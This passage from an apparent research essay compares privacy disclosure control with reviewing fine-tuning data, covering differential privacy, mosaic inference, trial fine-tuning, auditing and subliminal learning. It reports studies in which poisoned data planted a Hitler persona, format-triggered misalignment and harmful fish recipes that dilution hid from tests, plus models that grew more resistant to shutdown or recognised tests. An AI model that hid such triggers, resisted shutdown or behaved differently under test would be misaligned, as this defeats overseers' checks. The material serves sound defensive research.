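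Counts are the easiest case. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the publisher adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, a true count of 40 might come out as 38 or 43.

Suppose a reader knows every record in the clinic's file except Ann's, and thinks there is a 20% chance that she has diabetes, which is odds of 1 to 4. A release at ε = 0.5 can multiply these odds by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the chance can rise to at most about 29%. The same limit on the multiplier applies to a reader who starts with different odds, so the publisher doesn't need to find out what either reader knows.

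The guarantee also makes it possible to add up the risk from several releases, which is called composition. If the same person's record goes into m releases, the total is

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_m

If two hospitals each publish a table at ε = 0.5, the combined ε for a patient in both tables is at most 1, and neither hospital has to see the other's table. An agency can also set a limit on its total ε in advance and stop publishing when it reaches that limit.

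Differential privacy still lets readers learn about people in general. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as white alone in 2020. Anyone who knows that Jane Doe lives there can infer that she is probably white. The inference would be just as strong if Jane had never answered the census, so it doesn't violate her confidentiality. Abowd and colleagues argue that privacy protection should not try to prevent such inferences, because learning about populations is the purpose of a census.

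### The cost in accuracy and the 2026 ban

Abowd and colleagues tested the new method on the 2010 data. For the people who were easiest to expose, the attack's accuracy fell from 95% to 22%, about the same as guessing at random in proportion to the block's population. Swapping half of all households left the attack 78% accurate and made most statistics less accurate than the new method did. Withholding small counts under the Bureau's 1980 rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts.

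The noise still made the published data worse. *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong* (Ruggles 2024) criticizes the Bureau for deliberately adding error to every population statistic for every area smaller than a state. The error matters most in small places, because nine extra people hardly affect a city's count but can greatly change a block's. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a house that had at most five residents but was reported in the census as having 14. The National Academies' review, *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), called confidentiality an "important but not overriding" objective.

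The critics have since won the policy dispute, at least for now. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, bans the Bureau from adding noise to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead make data coarser, for example by rounding or using wider age ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) reports that officials have said noise erodes trust because advanced techniques are hard to explain.

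The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) states that the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't simply return to its 2010 method. The 2020 results will not change. The Bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish converting the American Community Survey, its large annual survey, by 2029. In August it had no release date for the survey's 2025 results, but it later scheduled them for October 29. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing the survey's five-year figures in January.

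The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. This seems right, because the order can change which methods the Bureau uses, but Dinur and Nissim's result still applies. The 2010 tables already grouped most adult ages into ranges, and the attack still worked. Without noise, the Bureau will have to publish much less about small areas or accept that outsiders can reconstruct some of the records.

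### Two hundred records at once

Differential privacy can also apply to fine-tuning. At each step, the training software limits how much any one example can change the model, adds up the examples' contributions, and adds random noise to the total. A model trained this way reveals little about any particular example, which matters when the examples are medical notes or private emails.

A developer who worries about a persona needs protection against many examples together. The guarantee does extend to groups. To get from one dataset to another that differs in k records, change one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of a result by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most

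e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

The 200 economics answers of Graham and colleagues show how quickly this limit becomes useless:

| ε | Limit for one example | Limit for 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | e^200 ≈ 7 × 10^86 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | e^20 ≈ 485 million |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | e^2 ≈ 7.4 |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | e^0.2 ≈ 1.2 |

At ε = 1, the 200 answers together could turn an extremely unlikely behaviour into a near certainty without violating the guarantee. Even a 7.4-fold limit is loose, because it allows a behaviour to go from 10% of answers to 74%. Practical training methods usually provide a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small probability of failure, and the allowed probability also grows with the size of the group.

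### Why a shared slant gets through

There is good reason to expect the model to change, although a large limit doesn't prove that it will. Suppose someone scores the political lean of each answer from 0 to 1 and publishes the average of all 200 with differential privacy. Replacing one answer can move the average by at most 1/200, or 0.005, so at ε = 1 the noise has an average size of 0.005. If a slanted set averages 0.3 and a balanced one averages 0.5, the gap is 40 times the average noise, so the published figure clearly shows which way the set leans while still protecting each answer.

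Private training treats a shared slant in a similar way. Two hundred examples that all pull the model in one direction produce a combined pull up to 200 times the limit for a single example, while the noise stays the same. Like the makeup of Lincoln County, the slant would still be there if any one answer were missing, so the guarantee doesn't prevent the model from learning it.

Experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that the shared pattern matters more than any particular example. In Paulo and colleagues' study, removing the most influential examples left most of the misalignment in place. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the broad misalignment largely disappeared when researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The model seems to have responded to the intent the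 examples implied, and hiding the details of one program would not hide an intent implied by thousands of them.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether differentially private fine-tuning prevents persona shifts. The added noise might weaken some shifts even when the privacy limit is too loose to guarantee anything. But *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses differential privacy while deliberately changing a model's behaviour, which would make little sense if the guarantee blocked patterns shared across training examples.

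### A limit strong enough for the whole set

A developer could choose a much smaller ε. At ε = 0.01, the noise in the published average has an average size of 0.5, which is half the scale. Noise that large would hide the slant, but it would also hide everything else the answers have in common.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 200 answers from its personnel department so that the model will follow its leave policy. A model trained on 200 unrelated answers instead would follow that policy 1% of the time. If the company trains at ε = 0.01, its model can follow the policy at most 7.4% of the time, because changing 200 records can raise the probability of a behaviour by a factor of at most 7.4. The same limit would apply to a political slant, because it doesn't depend on whether the developer wants the model to learn the pattern.

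A limit that stopped 200 examples from doing much harm would also hinder repairs, because it would restrict benign examples too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored a misaligned model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred benign examples.

Differential privacy is more promising when the harmful examples are a small part of a large file, as the biographical facts about Hitler were. At ε = 0.01, the limit for the 90 facts is e^0.9, or about 2.5, while the limit for the 3,000 ordinary examples around them is e^30, or about 10 trillion. In principle, the model could learn a great deal from the ordinary examples and little from the planted ones, but ε = 0.01 requires so much noise that it might learn almost nothing from 3,000 examples. The noise would matter less with millions of examples, so differential privacy could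 be a reasonable defence against a few planted examples in a very large training set. It would not help with the economics answers, where the slant is in the whole file.

Other methods restrict the direction in which a model changes rather than how much each example counts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the model already contains a pattern of internal activity that carries broad misalignment. Removing that pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned behaviour from 27.7% to zero. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways to block broad misalignment while letting the model learn its narrow task. Mixing in general examples, selected by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them, worked best overall.

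Unlike differential privacy, these methods can separate a persona from a leave policy. But the developer has to know which persona to block, and a developer worried about Nazi sympathies might not think to block a preference for consumption taxes. Kaczér and colleagues' best method also needs a model that already has the problem.

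## The case for testing the result: simulated attackers and trial fine-tuning

One way to learn what a collection reveals is to give it to an investigator and see what they find. The FBI did this in Operation Mosaic, and privacy researchers do it when they attack a data release to measure its weaknesses. Nobody has to describe the dangerous relationship in advance or decide which attributes to count. But the result holds only for that investigator, and another may know more or try harder.

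The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks in its guidance on anonymous data whether a "motivated intruder" could identify anyone. It defines the intruder as a reasonably competent person who starts with no prior knowledge of the people in the data, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question others who know more. It doesn't assume that the intruder can hack computers or is willing to commit burglary.

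This is a lower standard than Quist's, which assumes an expert reader who knows everything already released. But an organization can hire a real person who meets it to attempt the attack. The standard also rises as ordinary tools improve. A language model has identified two-thirds of a group of forum users for a few dollars each, so a competent intruder today would presumably use one. The test is worse at showing what friends and colleagues could work out, because the intruder starts without their personal knowledge, such as the few film ratings a colleague might remember.

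### Withholding as little as possible

When a test fails, the owner of the data has to decide what to hold back. Chang and Moskowitz, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed a method for this in *Parsimonious Downgrading and Decision Trees Applied to the Inference Problem* (1998). Downgrading means moving data from a restricted database to a less restricted one. Parsimonious downgrading means withholding just enough to block an inference, and weighing the secrecy gained against the usefulness lost.

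Their example is a table of nine people, and the table's owner wants to hide whether Tony got sunburned. The original table also lists height and weight.

| Name | Hair | Lotion | Sunburn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary | blonde | no | yes |
| Tipper | blonde | no | yes |
| Janet | blonde | yes | no |
| Paula | blonde | yes | no |
| Bill | brown | yes | no |
| Ken | brown | no | no |
| Al | brown | no | no |
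| Newt | red | no | yes |
| Tony | blonde | no | withheld |

Every other blonde who skipped the lotion burned, so Tony probably did too. To find such rules automatically, Chang and Moskowitz used a decision tree, a program that repeatedly splits the rows by whichever attribute leaves the least uncertainty about the result. The uncertainty that remains after a split by attribute A, in bits, is

H(result | A) = −Σₐ p(a) Σᵣ p(r | a) log₂ p(r | a)

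For the eight complete rows, this value is 0.50 for hair, 0.61 for lotion, 0.69 for height and 0.94 for weight. The program therefore splits by hair first. That split classifies the brown-haired people and the redhead, and lotion then separates the blondes perfectly.

The owner can remove the rule about Tony by also hiding Hillary's and Tipper's lotion entries. Hiding only Tipper's leaves the rule in place, supported by one example instead of two. If readers badly need both entries, Chang and Moskowitz accept that the owner may decide to let them work out Tony's sunburn.

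The two researchers later turned this into a repeating test. *A Decision Theoretical Based System for Information Downgrading* (Moskowitz and Chang, 2000) describes a system with three parts. A decision tree learns rules from the public rows, and a "guard" applies them to the private rows and measures how much they reveal. If they reveal too much, a third part blanks out some public entries and the test starts again. In a larger sunburn table, the rules correctly predicted the results for eight of nine private rows. There were about 120,000 ways to choose five entries to blank out, and trying every choice would be impractical in a realistic database, so the researchers looked for entries that supported the most revealing rules. Blanking out three entries about lotion would protect two people, but even five blanks could not remove the rule for redheads.

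The decision tree stands in for every possible reader. In 1998 Chang and Moskowitz argued that other methods wouldn't produce stronger rules than the tree, so a release that was safe against the tree would be safe against them too. Later experiments give good reason to doubt this.

### One model to infer the secret, another to protect it

A message sent to Colin Powell in 1987 shows the difficulty a reviewer faces. The government released it twice, with different passages blacked out. One version mentions restructuring Egypt's debt, and the other includes a question about whether American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. A few years earlier, a newspaper had reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. Together, these details suggest that American officials hoped debt relief would secure passage for more such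 ships.

Rollings and Oard (2025), in *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, use this message to introduce an experiment on whether software can find such risks before a release. Their secrets were 4,000 question-answer pairs from HotpotQA, a public reading comprehension test. Each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two of which together contain the answer. They treated one of those two as the text awaiting release (the review set) and the other nine paragraphs as already public. For example, if the secret is that Jack Lemmon won a Best Actor award, one paragraph might name him as a star of *The Apartment* and another might report that its lead actor won the award.

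A model first tried to answer each question from all ten paragraphs. The researchers then deleted the review paragraph's sentences (usually about four) one at a time and noted which deletions turned a right answer into a wrong one.

| Model | Secrets inferred | Blocked by deleting one sentence | Not blocked by any single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever, a specialised question-answering system | 2,722 | 639 | 2,083 |
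| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 990 | 1,380 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,935 | 1,032 | 903 |
| An older, simpler neural network | 1,697 | 261 | 1,436 |

There are several possible reasons why nobody could protect the 2,083 secrets from Beam Retriever, so the figure alone doesn't show that redaction is nearly hopeless. Sometimes the public paragraphs were enough by themselves, so no reviewer could have helped. Sometimes two sentences in the review paragraph each gave the missing fact, and deleting both might have worked. The answer may also have been in a model's training data, which is especially likely for language models trained on Wikipedia.

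Trying every deletion is practical for four sentences but not for an archive, so Rollings and Oard checked whether the models could pick the right sentence to delete without trying them all. Where a single deletion could work, GPT-4o and Llama each picked a correct sentence 54% of the time, no better than chance. Beam Retriever succeeded in 602 of its 639 cases, or 94%.

Those figures come from testing each model's deletions against that same model. A real reviewer has to stop any attacker, so the researchers also tested whether deletions that worked against one model would stop another. Beam Retriever was the best at inferring secrets, but its deletions blocked only 29% of the GPT-4o answers that a single deletion could block. Deleting a sentence that contained the answer, which takes no reasoning, blocked 35%. GPT-4o's deletions blocked 45% when tested against Beam Retriever.

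One reason is that a strong investigator is hard to stop. Beam Retriever could identify a useful deletion for only 639 questions, because on the rest it either failed anyway or succeeded whatever the researchers removed. GPT-4o had 990 answers that a single deletion could block, so Beam Retriever's choices could have blocked at most 65% of them. The models also relied on different sentences, so removing the one Beam Retriever relied on often left GPT-4o's answer intact.

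A second experiment used a database of linked facts and treated 150 of the links as secrets. RuleN, the weakest of three programs at inference, chose the deletions that most hindered the strongest program, though its lead over the third was not statistically significant. RuleN's predictions changed after a deletion for 39 of the 48 secrets that the researchers could analyse in detail, compared with 17 for the strongest program, so RuleN could suggest more deletions. Skill at inference is therefore a poor guide to skill at prevention, although one program was best at both when the researchers chose secrets that clustered around the same people or things.

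Testing a release with the best available model gives an agency a lower bound on what a capable outsider could infer. The test doesn't show which sentence to remove or what later models could infer.

### Training a copy and questioning it

A classification officer has to guess who will combine the pieces, but a reviewer of training data usually has the base model that will combine them. The reviewer can fine-tune a copy, ask the copy and the original the same questions, and delete the copy if it has changed in unwanted ways. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that the unintended effects of fine-tuning can be observed only through this kind of comparison, because they don't appear as a goal in the training data. The economics study by Graham and colleagues was in effect such a trial.

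A trial has to copy the real training closely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which draws on more than a million model answers, reports that emergent misalignment appears late in training, after the model has learned its narrow task. A reviewer who runs a shorter trial to save money could therefore approve a file that makes the model misaligned in the full run.

Trial fine-tuning also needs a suitable control. In the economics study, a reviewer without the balanced set for comparison would have attributed all of the right-trained model's movement to the slant. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, include such controls in a standard test for emergent misalignment. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they also trained a model on the same questions with acceptable answers. If only the model trained on the harmful answers misbehaves, those answers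 are the cause, since everything else is the same.

Questioning the model works better when the reviewer has also read the file. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) found that an AI auditor with access to the data and both models caught far more harmful fine-tuning than one that could only question the models.

### Predicting behaviour in one field from behaviour in another

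A reviewer can't test a model on every subject, so it would help if a few measurements could predict the rest. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues tested this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), using five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on flattering agreement with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine. They then measured how often each model showed the same trait in the field it was trained on and in others, such as home repair or cooking.

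The two rates follow a simple pattern after a conversion called the probit, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. In these units, the points for different models and training settings fall close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit, and α and β are constants that the researchers fit separately for each pair of fields. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 for medicine and home repair. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would then give unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time. If its medical rate were 84%, its repair rate would be about 54%.

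For all 14 pairs of fields in the main analysis, the line explained at least 90% of the variation. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so these settings reduced the spread of a trait mainly because the model learned less of it. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter for unsafe advice, so a reviewer who relies on a line fitted to one training method may misjudge another.

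In a harder test than fitting a line to known results, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median score was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the fifth model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, and in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice the score was below zero. The predictions are accurate enough to warn a reviewer that a trait will probably spread, but not to certify that a model will give unsafe advice less than 1% of the time.

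The measured rate also depends heavily on the instructions for judging what counts as unsafe. The researchers scored about 547,000 answers twice, using different instructions each time, and got rates of 25.4% and 4.3%. The straight-line pattern appeared both times, but a company that rejects models above 10% would reach opposite verdicts from the two rates.

This method has a more basic limitation for a true mosaic, because it starts from the rate of bad behaviour in the training field. Every training answer in the study openly displayed the trait, but the biographical facts about Hitler contain no bad behaviour. A reviewer who asked the trained model for more such facts would get harmless ones and have nothing to extrapolate from. The method suits the economics answers better, since a reviewer could measure their slant on taxation, but someone would first have to use other models to fit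 a line relating slant in economics to slant in criminal justice.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

Most studies of emergent misalignment test the fine-tuned model with at most about fifty questions, and some use fewer than ten. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, would be expected to give bad medical advice. Fine-tuned models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had changed. A reviewer who sees only the overall rate could therefore approve a model that has become deceptive, because its score is no worse than that of a model that has become rude.

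Even eight categories leave a lot out. Ye and colleagues optimised each of their datasets for one unwanted behaviour. When they checked 64 of the datasets for other behaviours, 67% made the model more likely to resist being shut down, though only eight targeted that. They suspect that fine-tuning had simply made the model more willing to engage with such questions. *AuditBench* (2026) describes models trained with known quirks so that others can practise finding them. A data bug made some of these models invent the user's side of the conversation, and the researchers had to correct it.

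Software can look for changes that nobody has specified. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give the original and altered models the same prompts, grouped by topic. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers on a topic and proposes a difference between the two models. A second language model then sees new answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the researchers keep the proposed difference only if it helps to tell the answers apart better than chance. To test the method, they instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and looked for the persona using only prompts about other topics. They recovered it in every run, on average from 65% of the topics.

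Testing a model after trial fine-tuning removes the need to guess its behaviour, but somebody still has to supply prompts that bring that behaviour out. A set of questions about stereotypes and common misconceptions might never lead a model to discuss its own identity. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does something alarming in one answer out of 1,000, the chance that 500 answers contain no example is 0.999^500, or about 61%. It takes about 3,000 answers to reduce that chance to 5%.

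Some behaviour appears only in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the file, the model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions. But 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were harmful when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

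A reviewer who had read the recipes might have thought to ask about fish. It generally makes sense to write test questions that borrow subjects and formats from the training file. To find the Hitler persona that one set gave a model, the reviewer would have had to copy the formatting instruction that activated it. Such questions are harder to write when no reader would notice the relevant feature.

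Recent models also sometimes identify their situation as a likely test, so good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence of how they will behave with real users.

### What a trial costs

Fine-tuning one model on one small dataset takes fairly little compute. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on a single high-end graphics processor took 2,519 seconds (42 minutes), while a method that predicts the effect of fine-tuning before training took 449 seconds. For a company that sells fine-tuning, the trial may cost almost nothing extra, because it has to train the customer's model anyway and can test it before handing it over.

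Testing a model often costs more than the trial fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues collect ten answers to each open-ended question, so their full set could take around 32,000 answers per model, each scored by two other models. One trial may not be enough, because Ye and colleagues found that some side effects disappear when they train on the same data again. If an effect appears in 60% of training runs, a single trial misses it 40% of the time, and three trials all miss it about 6% of the time.

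The amount of testing grows much faster for a developer who assembles a training set from many sources. Two sources that are harmless separately may be harmful together, and twenty sources can form more than a million combinations. The developer can test the final mixture, but if the test finds a problem, identifying the combination responsible could take many more trial runs.

Running trials on a smaller model is one way to save money. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% of them had the same side effect on a model eight times larger. But all of these datasets had already affected the small model, so the result doesn't show how many datasets affect a large model but not a small one. The biographical facts could easily be one such dataset, because a small model may not have learned enough about Hitler's life to identify him.

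## How training on data differs from disclosing it

Training on data differs from disclosing it in several ways, only some of which help the developer. A developer can test a fine-tuning file on a copy of the model, but a classification officer can't test documents on the foreign analysts who might combine them. Training and disclosure also differ in the kind of harm they do, the effect of adding more data, and whether anyone can undo them.

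### True facts and invented characters

Disclosure causes harm by revealing something true. If the Army's combat ratings suggest that many units are unready, an enemy gains an advantage only if those units really are unready. A false conclusion can also hurt people, as when an investigator puts the wrong name on an anonymous record, but it doesn't expose the real secret.

Training a model on facts can do harm even if the facts are already known and don't describe the model. The 90 biographical answers described Adolf Hitler, not GPT-4.1, yet the model sometimes gave his name as its own after training on them. It could link the answers to Hitler only if it had already learned about him in pretraining. Officials who review a document for release worry less about facts that everyone knows, but a reviewer of training data may need to worry about them more.

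The persona can also come from fiction. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on stories in which a character much like a helpful assistant had one distinctive habit and a rival had another. After training, the models tended to show the habit of the character they resembled. When a prompt told them to be dismissive or sarcastic, they showed the rival's habit instead. The stories disclose nothing about the world, so a reviewer looking for secrets would find none.

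*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on a character can make it perform the character fluently with surprisingly little change in what it internally treats as true. But in emergent misalignment, what the model treated as true shifted on topics well beyond the harmful subject of the training data.

A reviewer of training data therefore has to ask how a set will affect what the model says, while section 1.7(e) of the executive order covers what a set reveals. The 200 economics answers reveal only that their writer favoured one school of economics, which is harmless to know. Any harm would come from what the model later says about criminal justice to people who have never seen the file.

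### One base model instead of every possible reader

When Netflix released its subscribers' film ratings, it could not find out what those subscribers had told their colleagues about films, and outsiders have only learned more since. In fine-tuning, the new data is combined with what the base model already learned, and that model stays the same until someone replaces it. The effect of a training file depends on the model that receives it, just as whether the comments in *EDPS v SRB* counted as personal data depended on who received them. But a developer usually knows which model will receive the file.

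This advantage disappears when someone publishes a training set. The publisher doesn't know which models people will train on it, and some of those models don't exist yet.

Subliminal learning is the extreme case of a dataset's effect depending on the model trained on it. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student usually starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about owls, yet it often begins to name owls as its favourite animal. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. In the most successful setup, the student named cats 87% of the time.

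*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined how closely the teacher and student models must be related, using several versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Some versions started with different random weights, and some were trained on the same text in a different order. A run counted as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did.

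| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting numbers, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting numbers and text order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The two models don't have to share either property, but the effect is far stronger when they are the same model. The gains in the lower rows would look even smaller if they included the failed runs.

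Other experiments found no transfer between unrelated models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same pattern for a skill, using a teacher that counted the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student from the same base model improved at this after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, though it stayed far below the teacher. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

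Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only those frequencies. The resulting lists retained between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia models and between 5% and 36% in OLMo models. Shuffling the National Security Council's list of titles might have made it harmless, but shuffling the teacher's numbers would leave much of their effect on Pythia.

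Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in 12.9% without them, not much above the 8.9% before training.

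Calling subliminal learning an artifact now seems too strong. Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia while training the whole model, and Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can produce it too but needs far more data. But the choice of method clearly matters. On the same 25,800 sequences, the student named cats only 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 87% with the smallest add-on. If a trial uses a different method from the real run, reviewers could therefore clear a file that later changes the model. They could also clear such a file if they ask the wrong questions, because some of the students answered "Qwen" when Feng and colleagues asked for their favourite animal, yet kept mentioning the teacher's animal in answers to everyday requests.

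Some hidden effects carry over to unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports this for preference data, where each example pairs a better answer with a worse one, when someone has selected the pairs that fit a hidden trait. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted lines to five models and showed that the spread of an openly bad habit also varies less between models.

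### The odds of a famous persona

*The persona selection model* offers a simple way to think about how examples combine. Pretraining gives a model many hypotheses about what kind of character the assistant is. Each training example then strengthens the hypotheses that predicted its answer and weakens the ones that didn't. For a single persona compared with the ordinary assistant, the arithmetic is

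odds after training = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here rᵢ is how many times likelier example i is if the assistant is that persona than if it is the ordinary assistant.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a famous persona starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 and that each example is ten times likelier under it:

- after one example, the odds are 10/10,000, or 1 to 1,000
- after four, they are 10⁴/10,000, or even
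- after six, they are 10⁶/10,000, or 100 to 1

Any one of these examples raises the odds of the persona to only 1 to 1,000, so a reviewer who considers it alone could reasonably approve it, even though the six together make the persona almost certain.

If the data also includes ordinary examples that are each twice as likely under the ordinary assistant, each one halves the odds. Six reduce the odds from 100:1 to about 1.6:1. A seventh reduces them to about 0.8:1, which makes the ordinary assistant slightly more likely again.

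Fame can matter more than uniqueness because a famous persona starts with higher odds. Suppose a thousand obscure people fit the six facts as well as the famous person does, and each starts at odds of 1 to 10 billion. Together they start at about 1 to 10 million, which is a thousand times less likely than the famous person. The six facts multiply everyone's odds equally, so the famous persona stays a thousand times more likely than the others combined and comes to dominate. This happens even though the facts look safe by the standard of k-anonymity, because they fit 1,001 people equally well.

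The opposite can happen with someone obscure. If the six facts fit only one person, and the odds for that person start at 1 to 10 billion, the odds after training are still only 1 to 10,000. The model remains an ordinary assistant even though the facts identify the person. A reviewer who judged files by how many people fit the facts would reject this file and approve the dangerous one.

The calculation also shows how extra data can lower the risk in training. Someone who has published six identifying facts about a patient can't undo the disclosure by publishing seven more that don't identify the patient. False details can mislead readers, but they work poorly on anyone who already has the true ones. More true facts tend to bring a careful reader closer to the right name. In training, there is no correct persona for the data to reveal, so a developer can use more data to shift the odds in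 either direction.

### How loosely the calculation fits

Training only loosely resembles this calculation. It adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps and may go through a file several times, at a speed the developer chooses, whereas the formula counts each example once. A reader's comment on *the persona selection model* suggests that fine-tuning approximates this kind of reasoning with the right settings, but that the usual settings give each new document more weight than a pretraining document.

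Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each example is independent evidence. Two hundred economics answers from the same school overlap heavily, so the later ones should count for less. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives some support for this, though its experiment used only one model. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than the controls could explain, as one would expect if bad advice on a new subject is stronger evidence about the adviser than more bad advice on the same subject.

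The factor of ten may also be too high. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports that 32 biographical facts in a prompt, without any training, made a model adopt benign identities 97% of the time, or at odds of about 32 to 1. If such a persona starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, each fact needs to multiply the odds by only about 1.5 on average to reach that level.

The most serious objection is that the theory can explain almost any result afterwards. A critic in the same comments pointed out that careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones, so if training on insecure code had left models harmless, supporters could have said the code pointed to an incompetent author. A defender of the post replied that the training examples insert security holes for no apparent reason, which doesn't look like carelessness. The critic answered that real programmers make such mistakes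 every day. Both arguments depend on starting odds and ratios that nobody had measured before the experiment.

The ratios can be measured, at least roughly. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, describe a score based on how an instruction such as "You really love owls" changes the probability of an answer:

log rᵢ = log Pr(answer | question, instruction) − log Pr(answer | question)

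If the model with the instruction represents the persona and the model without it represents the ordinary assistant, this is the logarithm of the ratio in the odds formula. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios. A list of numbers might be only 1.01 times as likely with the instruction as without it, which nobody would notice, but a thousand such lists multiply the odds by about 21,000.

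A related score compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. Researchers can use it to select examples from an ordinary dataset that give a model a trait they chose in advance, which is better evidence than an explanation after the fact. But someone has to name the trait before calculating the score, and according to the notes, the result also depends on the training procedure and on what the model already represents.

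*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that weight shifts between personas and that the model's handling of personas also breaks down. If so, no set of odds over personas would fully describe the result.

### What ordinary examples do in practice

According to the odds formula, the dataset that gave GPT-4.1 a Hitler persona should have left no trace of that persona. If each of the 90 biographical answers multiplies the odds of the persona by ten, together they raise the odds by a factor of 10⁹⁰. If each of the 3,000 ordinary examples halves the odds, together they lower them by a factor of about 10⁹⁰³.

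In most conversations it did. But Dubiński and colleagues report that the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name with the formatting instruction that all 90 biographical questions shared. The formula fails because it computes one total for the whole file, whereas the model learned to behave differently depending on the format.

The same researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. When the code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the prompt also asked for answers as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned. Raising the share of insecure code to 90% increased this to only 25.0%. The ordinary chat made the misalignment much harder to find but not much weaker in the context where it appeared.

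Other studies found that dilution works to varying degrees:

- Wang and colleagues kept the file at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to reach 75%. A pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters had already increased at 5%, when their misalignment test still showed nothing.
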